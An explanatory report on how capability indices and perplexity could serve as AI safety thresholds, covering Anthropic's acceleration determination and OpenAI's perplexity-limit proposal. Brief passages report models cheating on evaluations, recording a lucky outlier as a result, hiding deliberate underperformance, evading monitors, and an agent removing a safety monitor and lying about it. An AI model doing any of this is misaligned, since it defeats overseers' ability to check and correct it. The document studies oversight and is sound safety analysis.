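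The two rules also change differently over time. METR's template keeps its reference point in early 2024, so it covers more new models each year, while the AI Act's threshold should rise because its definition follows the most advanced models. In the JRC example, nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference. If o1-preview, the early version of o1 in their table, became the reference, only two of the nine would still meet the threshold. The other seven would be as useful to an attacker as before, although the attacker might by then have a better model.

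## Anthropic's use of an index to detect faster progress

The rules at Microsoft and in the EU depend on how capable a model is, whereas Anthropic uses a capability index to track how fast its models are improving, because its safety policy has a threshold for the pace of progress. In November 2026, the company announced that it had met this threshold. For the previous seven months, the index had pointed to faster progress, while Anthropic had argued that it had not yet met the threshold.

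The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model in April, explains how the company applied version 3.1 of the policy. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it automates AI research and so dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's shorthand for the second condition is two years of progress in one.

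The threshold addresses the concern that AI could speed up research, leading sooner to better AI that speeds up research further. Anthropic wants the threshold to be crossed early in this feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. It counts only the acceleration that comes from AI, because hiring more researchers or opening a new data centre could otherwise cross the threshold without any feedback loop. Anthropic also does not assume that doubling each researcher's output doubles the pace of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

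### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

For earlier models, Anthropic relied on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them presumably lacked skills it would need to speed up research, so failure ruled out that danger. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. In one task, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Three of the tasks have a 40-hour threshold, and the model missed only the one for writing a compiler.

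It also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. When it had to speed up the training of a language model, it moved the computation into an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs from the scores.

Passing the tests settled little, as Karnofsky had warned about tests of this kind. The tasks have clear goals and results that a computer can check, while a researcher must decide what is worth trying and whether to believe the outcome.

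Anthropic had to rely on softer evidence. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on its own daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures the system card describes, the model reran identical code in most of about 160 experiments to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

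Anthropic describes this conclusion as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer and admits that the basis for it is hard to show to outsiders. An index seemed likely to be easier to inspect.

### The Anthropic ECI and the slope ratio

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) uses Epoch AI's method of fitting model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. The April version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The internal benchmarks let Anthropic score a model before release, but they prevent outsiders from reproducing the result. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

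Anthropic does not attach a threshold to the AECI score itself. It looks for a bend in the line of scores over time, as follows:

1. Take each Claude model's highest AECI score across its thinking and effort settings.
2. Drop every model that did not beat the ones before it.
3. Choose one of the remaining models as the breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
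4. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

The result is the slope ratio:

slope ratio = recent rise per year / earlier rise per year

A ratio of 1 means that the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means that it has doubled.

Figures that Anthropic published with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, allow an estimate of the slope ratio. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best scores had risen by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, scored 5.8 points above that trend line. The trend itself would have added about 2.3 points in two months, so if Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, the best score rose by 8.1 points. That is a rate of 48 points a year, which gives a slope ratio of 48/13.6, or about 3.6.

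Now move the breakpoint back, so that the recent period covers six months instead of two. The old trend would have added 6.8 points in that time, and the extra 5.8 makes 12.6. That is 25 points a year, with a slope ratio of about 1.9. In general,

slope ratio ≈ 1 + J/(s × t)

where J is the new model's height above the old line, s is the old slope and t is the time since the breakpoint in years. The same jump looks like a near doubling or a near quadrupling, depending on the period over which someone spreads it.

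This simplified version ignores any models between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted the lines properly, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Whether a rule requiring action at a ratio of 2 took effect would therefore have depended on which breakpoint its drafters had chosen.

### How firm the bend was

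The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. In the worked example with the two-month period, each point of error in the model's score changes the slope ratio by 0.44.

Anthropic estimated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars are probably too narrow, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, such refits vary only about half as much as averages over completely new sets of benchmarks would. The AECI is not a simple average, but it probably has a similar problem. And Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

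Anthropic also repeated the analysis without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. The upward bend remained, though its size varied a good deal. In a walk-forward analysis, the company refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a real risk because the newest point, at the end of the line, has the most influence on the slope, and there are no later scores to correct it.

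Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for the AECI. Ho and colleagues had estimated one for detecting accelerations with the original method. In their simulations, the method detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but its false-positive rate averaged 38%.

With a rate that high, an alarm is weak evidence. Suppose that someone puts the chance of a real doubling at one in five. Even if the method never misses one, an alarm raises the chance only to about 40%:

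0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 0.40

This would be acceptable for a rule that starts an investigation, but if the rule stopped development, most of the stops would be unnecessary.

A real acceleration can also have causes unrelated to automated research. In the public data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. If reasoning models also explain the 2024 break, the index recorded nearly the doubling that Anthropic's threshold describes, but from a cause the threshold is meant to exclude.

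### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic knew that the index could not identify a cause, so it used the slope ratio only to rule out acceleration. If the line does not bend, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not speeding up its research, but if it does, the company has to investigate. The slope ratio therefore worked as a screening trigger for a threshold on the rate of progress.

The index could keep rising in a straight line even as Anthropic came to depend heavily on AI for its research. New ideas may become harder to find just as AI starts to help, and the two effects could cancel out.

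In April the line did bend, and Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

**People made the advances.** Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail. Model size is also a plausible explanation that doesn't involve automation, since Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models before it. *Claude Mythos #3*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully, and that this would put the model above the trend.

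**The index measures past progress.** Mythos Preview's score reflects the research that went into building it, which older models assisted. Its own contribution to research would appear only in its successors' scores. This argument is correct, but it is awkward for a company to rely on repeatedly. By the time those scores arrive, the company is assessing one of the successors, and the same argument applies to it. A threshold applied to one model at a time might therefore not be crossed even if the company's pace of progress doubled.

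**AI speeds up progress less than it raises researchers' productivity.** Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. The company therefore estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, and thought that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold.

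Anthropic did not publish the full calculation, but a common formula shows what these figures imply. If u is the productivity multiplier and e is a constant called the elasticity,

progress multiplier = u^e

If a 40-fold uplift exactly doubles progress, e is about 0.19. A fourfold uplift then speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. The result depends almost entirely on e, and nobody had direct evidence of its value at such levels of AI assistance. If e were 0.5, a fourfold uplift would be enough to double progress.

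In the first weeks of internal use, staff reported several cases in which Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is good evidence against sudden autonomous discovery but much weaker evidence against acceleration, because research would also speed up if a thousand experiments each finished a day sooner, even if none led to a discovery.

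The first reason mattered most. It could not have come from an index, because it was based on asking people what they had done.

### On trend or above it

Outside observers disagreed about whether there was an acceleration to explain. The newsletter *Forecasting AI Futures* interpreted the jump as a huge acceleration. Its *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the link between index scores and METR's time horizons to estimate that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans 87 working hours, against about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. This estimate extrapolates that link far beyond the models used to establish it. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend on a narrower index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks.

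According to thezvi, the writer Ramez Naam put the AECI results on Epoch's public scale and found that Mythos Preview was above the trend for Anthropic's own models but not above the trend for the best models of all companies. He drew the calmer conclusion that Anthropic had caught up, since Claude models had long trailed OpenAI's on the index and this one had narrowly overtaken them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the comparison meant anything. The blog's own view is that Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models, because the weaknesses that had always held those models back on the index still applied to this one.

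Anthropic's threshold concerns the effect of AI on progress. The company's own record is the natural place to look for that effect, since its staff use its best models before anyone else. But catching up is easier than leading, because a company can learn from what its rivals have already shown to be possible. If only one company's trend line bends, the cause could be either AI's effect on progress or catching up.

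METR was sceptical of Anthropic's evidence for a different reason. In February, before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had published a Risk Report with a section on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was nearly useless for judging the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In earlier research, METR had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

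METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not criticize how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The criticism of surveys still applies to the Mythos Preview card, which used a sample of 18 staff and self-reported productivity. The slope ratio partly addressed METR's last objection because it can detect partial acceleration.

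### From one jump to a steeper line

Anthropic interpreted April as a single jump. If that was right, later models would settle on a line parallel to the old one rather than keep pulling away from it, as they would if the pace had changed.

Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, seemed to support the single-jump explanation, since it scored only about 1 point above the line through Opus 4.6, within the error bars. But the method counts only models that set a new high score, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it had no effect on the slope ratio. This rule suits a measure of the frontier but leaves very few points to fit.

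In April 2026, a single jump in capability was hard to distinguish from a faster rate of progress. If Anthropic's pace had risen in October 2025 from 13.6 points a year to 1.9 times that, its best model would have been about 6 points above the old trend line by April 2026, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. By November 2026 it would be about 13 points above the line, whereas a single jump would have left it 5.8 points above.

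The estimates in later system cards were below the top of the April range but still well above 1. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in a card for one of its small Haiku models. Anthropic did not base the safeguards for individual releases on these ratios. When it released Claude Opus 5, for example, it compared the model's biological risk and hacking skills directly with those of its other models.

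The strongest evidence of faster progress came from data that included three unreleased Anthropic models, trained between July and October. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining research at Anthropic, with access to internal scores, computing and staffing data, and about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result, published on 5 November. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

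With only the public models, as thezvi points out, an observer could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. That argument no longer held once the internal models were included. A regulator would have missed this if they had calculated the slope ratio from published scores or relied on a company that did not count its internal models. A company near a threshold could also keep its public slope down by not releasing its best models.

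### What METR could and could not settle

METR had much better access than earlier outside reviewers, but the AECI result was only as reliable as its data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The 1.4 figure makes Naam's argument from April relevant again, since some of Anthropic's acceleration may still be catching up. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, and METR was unsure how far the finding extends to messier work.

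METR also examined the cause of the acceleration, which an index cannot identify. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply expanded its training compute faster. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings, that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

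That last point partly vindicates the first reason Anthropic gave in April. People may well have produced the gains that went into Mythos Preview, and AI may have become the main cause afterwards. If so, the gains people produced would have triggered an automatic rule a few months before the threshold was actually met.

Staff using the most capable internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. With the elasticity implied by Anthropic's April estimates, a 12-fold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.6. METR's estimates suggest a somewhat larger effect. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace in a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and for most of that year staff had weaker models than the one they rated at 12-fold.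 Anthropic may therefore have set the elasticity too low in April, though self-reported productivity is a poor basis for a precise correction.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out.

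### The determination of 10 November

By then, Anthropic had a new version of the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this version, which is in the RSP that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

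In April, Anthropic had said that it cared about AI's own contribution to the speedup. Under the July wording, as Cotra paraphrases it, the overall pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause. A speedup of 1.9, of which AI accounts for about 1.7, is closer to meeting the July test than the April one. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

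The first official hint came in the registration statement, or S-1, that Anthropic had to file with the US financial regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Cotra, the statement said in early November that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic estimated the acceleration in the AECI trend at 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. It accepted that a change of slope now described the trend better than the single jump it had reported earlier, but it still believed that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research.

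The blog post objects that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling, because 32 of its 100 refits of the index gave a ratio of 2 or more. The objection is fair. The share of refits is not a true probability, since the refits mostly measure how much the answer depends on the mix of benchmarks. But they leave out other sources of uncertainty, so the real uncertainty is larger, and an index that reaches the threshold in about a third of its refits cannot rule out a doubling. By Anthropic's own logic, the other evidence had to rule it out instead.

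A day later, Anthropic amended the S-1. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. In the passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic also said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

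The index therefore did not trigger the determination. The quoted passage does not name the AECI, and the latest published estimate was still just below 2. The AECI very probably informed Anthropic's judgement of its overall rate of progress, since it was the company's main published measure of that rate. But the deciding factor was a forecast, based on internal estimates, which suggested that progress might speed up further. Anthropic could act on this forecast because of the words "observe or expect".

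The same wording can just as easily delay a determination, because nobody outside the company can say exactly when it should have begun to expect a doubling. Anthropic concedes in the filing that it recognised past significant accelerations only after they happened. If the pace changed in October 2025, Anthropic took about 13 months to reach a determination, and most of that delay came from deciding what the bend in the index meant. Ho and colleagues' method detected a simulated doubling in two to three months.

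### The safeguards

Crossing the threshold does not trigger a fixed list of measures, as it would under a simple if-then commitment. Version 3 of the RSP still requires Anthropic to address whether it has crossed its thresholds, but emphasizes an overall assessment of risk. The exact moment of crossing matters less to the company if it already has the safeguards it considers necessary.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happened inside its own AI development by the time it reached this threshold of acceleration. Security matters because a stolen model could start the same feedback loop elsewhere, and monitoring matters because an AI system that does much of the research has many chances to interfere with its successors. Anthropic's August risk report still placed the threshold in the future, so the company had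 about three months to finish these preparations before it announced that it had crossed the threshold.

Where the filing announces the determination, it does not announce any new safeguard. The protections released with Fable 5.2 the day before address other dangers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes classifiers for hacking and biology, like Fable 5's. In early testing, they blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's classifiers, although Anthropic considers them equally robust.

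One set of safeguards did concern AI research, but it dates from June. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's classifiers also restricted work on frontier models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models calls these measures frontier LLM development safeguards. They make it harder for other companies to accelerate their research with Claude, but they do nothing about a feedback loop inside Anthropic, whose own researchers reported the 12-fold gain.

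In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, the strictest limit it placed on a model during this period. It did so because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, not because of the slope ratio. Anthropic said that the RSP had not required the decision.

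## OpenAI's proposal to set thresholds by perplexity

Anthropic could measure its acceleration only after it had built several models at the faster pace. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that could apply earlier, based on a score that developers can track during training.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of data. The resulting model is called a base model. Pachocki thinks later techniques mostly bring out what the base model can already do, so he considers the quality of its predictions the best guide to how fast AI is advancing.

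Pachocki therefore proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of sufficient progress, which is a successor to the chain-of-thought monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of unsafe behaviour. He wants a first limit soon because he thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which would probably outpace improvements in monitoring.

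Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's statement on human control. First, there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Second, developers should have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. The statement calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison is loose because an IQ score places a person within a population, while perplexity has no obvious human average. Setting a limit relative to people would therefore require another measure of human ability.

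Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also gave no timetable. It concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, which using a number was supposed to reduce.

### How to calculate perplexity

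At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives them these invented probabilities:

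| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average of the last column, 2.30, is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is e^2.30, or about 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that assigned a probability of 0.20 to "chocolate" and the same probabilities as this model to the other tokens in the table would have a log-perplexity of 1.96 and a perplexity of about 7.

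OpenAI reports log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The middle column below shows the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token (the geometric mean, e^(−log-perplexity)).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
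|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

These small differences compound. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the real code a probability about three million times higher than a model at 0.91 does.

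### Monitorability as the first condition

Monitorability is how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI wants it to be the main criterion for passing the first threshold because more capable models have become harder to monitor. According to The Rundown AI, Pachocki explained that written reasoning is becoming less useful to overseers as models mix it with tool use, learn to game the monitoring or stop reasoning in readable text.

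OpenAI's September safety overview found its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In tests, most of which told the model to evade oversight, Astra sometimes escaped the monitors and hid that it was underperforming on purpose. Those conditions were artificial, but according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

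OpenAI has not published a pass mark. One possible test is to have a model attempt sabotage many times and count how often the monitors detect it. If they caught all 100 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only if the model behaved the same way in real use. An average over all tasks could also be misleading, because a model may be easy to monitor when it has to reason at length and hard to monitor when it can act without writing much down.

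Monitorability helps protect against a developer losing control of its own model. It does little about theft, because a thief has no reason to keep the monitors running. A threshold that required only good monitoring could therefore let a developer build a more dangerous model without improving its security.

### Why predicting text might measure general ability

Developers have perplexity scores from the start of pretraining, because pretraining works by reducing log-perplexity on the training data. They can also measure perplexity at any point on text kept out of the training data. A rule could therefore require them to stop a training run when the score reached the limit, before anyone had turned the base model into a product. Perplexity is also continuous, so it falls when a model raises the probability of the correct token from 5% to 20%, whereas a benchmark question usually counts only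 as right or wrong.

Several faults of benchmarks matter less when measuring perplexity. The correct token is whatever the author wrote, so there is no answer key that can be wrong. Testing needs no harness or effort setting, and no classifier blocks the question. The same text can also be used to compare GPT-3.5 with the newest models, whereas most benchmarks are too hard for GPT-3.5 or too easy for the newest models.

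Perplexity also has an advantage over training-compute thresholds because it falls when developers find better methods as well as when they use more computing power. Pachocki argues, in a passage quoted by Mint's *Explained*, that perplexity would remain a shared measure no matter how much AI had automated the research.

Perplexity has a floor, although it does not saturate as a fixed exam does. Even a perfect predictor could not know which of two equally sensible names a programmer would choose for a variable. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor is, and that smaller improvements will mean larger leaps in ability as models approach it. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's test text would have closed 37% of the remaining gap if the floor were 0.50, and 58% if it were 0.65. Limits set at equal intervals could therefore allow a bigger jump in ability at each step.

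### From prediction to benchmark scores

Research supports a link between prediction loss and ability. Du et al. (2024) trained models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and compared their loss with their results on 12 tasks. Loss predicted performance only once it had fallen below a certain level, which fits Pachocki's account of abilities that appear as the score falls. But the models all used the same training data, tokenization and design, whereas a rule would apply to competing companies' models, which can differ in all three.

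Average loss covers every token in a text, while a task may depend on only a few of them. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.20 and a wrong answer 0.30. Raising the right answer to 0.28 improves the log-perplexity but leaves the score on that question at zero. Raising it to 0.31 makes the model's answer correct, provided the wrong answer stays at 0.30. Perplexity can therefore fall smoothly while what the model gets right changes suddenly, and the perplexity curve doesn't show when those changes will happen.

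Training data can also affect benchmark scores directly. In controlled experiments, *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models did better on benchmarks whose words and word frequencies resembled those of their training data. Perplexity probably has the same weakness. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no more capable in general.

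The evidence for OpenAI's particular levels is weaker still. Pachocki reports that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a perplexity of about 0.76. But thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the models were improving in many ways at once, so the timing does not prove that lower perplexity was the cause. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test of the theory because he made it beforehand, but it does not name a specific ability that models at that level could turn out to lack.

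### Objections that better measurement could fix

Log-perplexity depends on how the model splits text into tokens. In the chocolate example, the model gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.0001. Suppose a second model splits "chocolate" into two tokens but gives the sentence the same probability. The total negative log-probability of 9.21 is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so log-perplexity falls from 2.30 to 1.84. The second model seems better, although both models predict the sentence equally well.

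The remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) / number of bytes

The sentence takes up 23 bytes, and both models score 0.58 bits per byte.

This problem may already affect OpenAI's curve. Thezvi reports some concern that the published scores do not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The curve would then understate progress since GPT-4.

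Scores also depend on the test text, so companies can compare them only if they all use the same text. Microsoft showed that this is possible by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test texts.

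A shared text has to stay hidden from developers, because leaks distort perplexity as well as benchmark scores. If a model at 0.80 had memorised 5% of the tokens in the test, spread evenly through it, and gave them probabilities near 1, its score would fall to 0.76, the level that Pachocki associates with new mathematics. OpenAI tests on internal code partly to avoid this. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company deliberately excludes such data from training.

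One hidden text would still favour some models over others. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised reporting perplexity on a single body of text that mixes many kinds of language. They built a test that covers 546 domains. OpenAI's code is narrower than most such collections. A developer near a limit could keep its model's perplexity on code high by training on less code, while the model improved in biology or persuasion. Hidden texts from many fields would make that harder, but someone would have to decide how much each field counted, as with the weights of a benchmark index.

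### Objections that remain

Using a hidden text and a per-byte score would not help with abilities that models gain after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that written step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's own curve as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5, which came out between them, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level could have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

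Pachocki could reply that GPT-4's pretraining made useful reasoning possible, so a limit at that level would have come before the reasoning models. That is a fair defence of limiting base models, but it doesn't help a regulator predict how far later training will take a model that has already passed. Two companies could start from base models with equal perplexity and finish with very different products. Measuring the final model's perplexity would not solve this either. Later training rewards useful answers instead of accurate prediction of other people's text, so perplexity would be a poor measure of what the model had gained.

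In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) objects more broadly that perplexity has no clear link to autonomy or misuse, though he accepts that developers should have to demonstrate control before scaling further. He would instead test models in isolated environments to see which tasks they complete and whether they respect limits on their access. These tests would measure dangerous behavior more directly, but most need a finished agent, so developers could not use them to decide whether to stop a pretraining run partway through. OpenAI proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which would allow developers to use both perplexity thresholds and tests like O'Shei's.

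Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published curve, because they have neither the test text nor the base models behind it. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Microsoft has shown that another company can run the test, but it used its own model, so its result does not verify OpenAI's curve.

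To verify perplexity, an inspector would need a hidden text and direct access to each base model. The inspector would also have to confirm that the model tested was the one behind the company's products, not an earlier or weaker version. With that access, perplexity would be easier to check than most benchmarks, because the same model and text should give almost the same number every time.

### Perplexity or a benchmark index

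| | Perplexity | Benchmark index |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Available throughout pretraining | Most informative after later training |
| Comparability | Needs the same text and a per-byte score | Covers different companies, but depends on the tests, harness and settings |
| Verification | Needs access to base models | Outsiders can test released models, but not internal ones |
| Link to harm | Indirect, and misses gains from later training and reasoning | Indirect, but includes those gains where the benchmarks test them |

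Perplexity could therefore limit a training run before the finished model exists, while an index could catch a model that improved unexpectedly afterwards. A rule that used only perplexity would miss improvements made after that run, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress before 2026. With only an index, safeguards would usually start after the developer had already created the model, when someone could steal it or use it inside the company.

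If OpenAI used both perplexity and another evaluation, it would also have to decide what to do when the results conflict. It has not said whether a low perplexity alone would count as passing a threshold, or whether another evaluation could override it.

### Support for publishing, less for a limit

Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Several people outside the company welcomed the data more clearly than the proposed limit. The blog thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thanking OpenAI and adding that Anthropic had shared less. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on. The blog describes perplexity as a useful measure that misses at least half the picture, and calls for every frontier developer to publish its scores even if they are not yet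 comparable.

Microsoft promised to keep sharing its pretraining progress on a common test text, which commits it to transparency but not to a ceiling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. According to thezvi, Anthropic had a legal reason to be careful because it had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

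### Anthropic's proposals of the same day

On 30 November, the day of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that it should slow down enough to be safe. He proposes five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

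1. Companies must assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government bodies or approved third parties must test and audit models, and authorities can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
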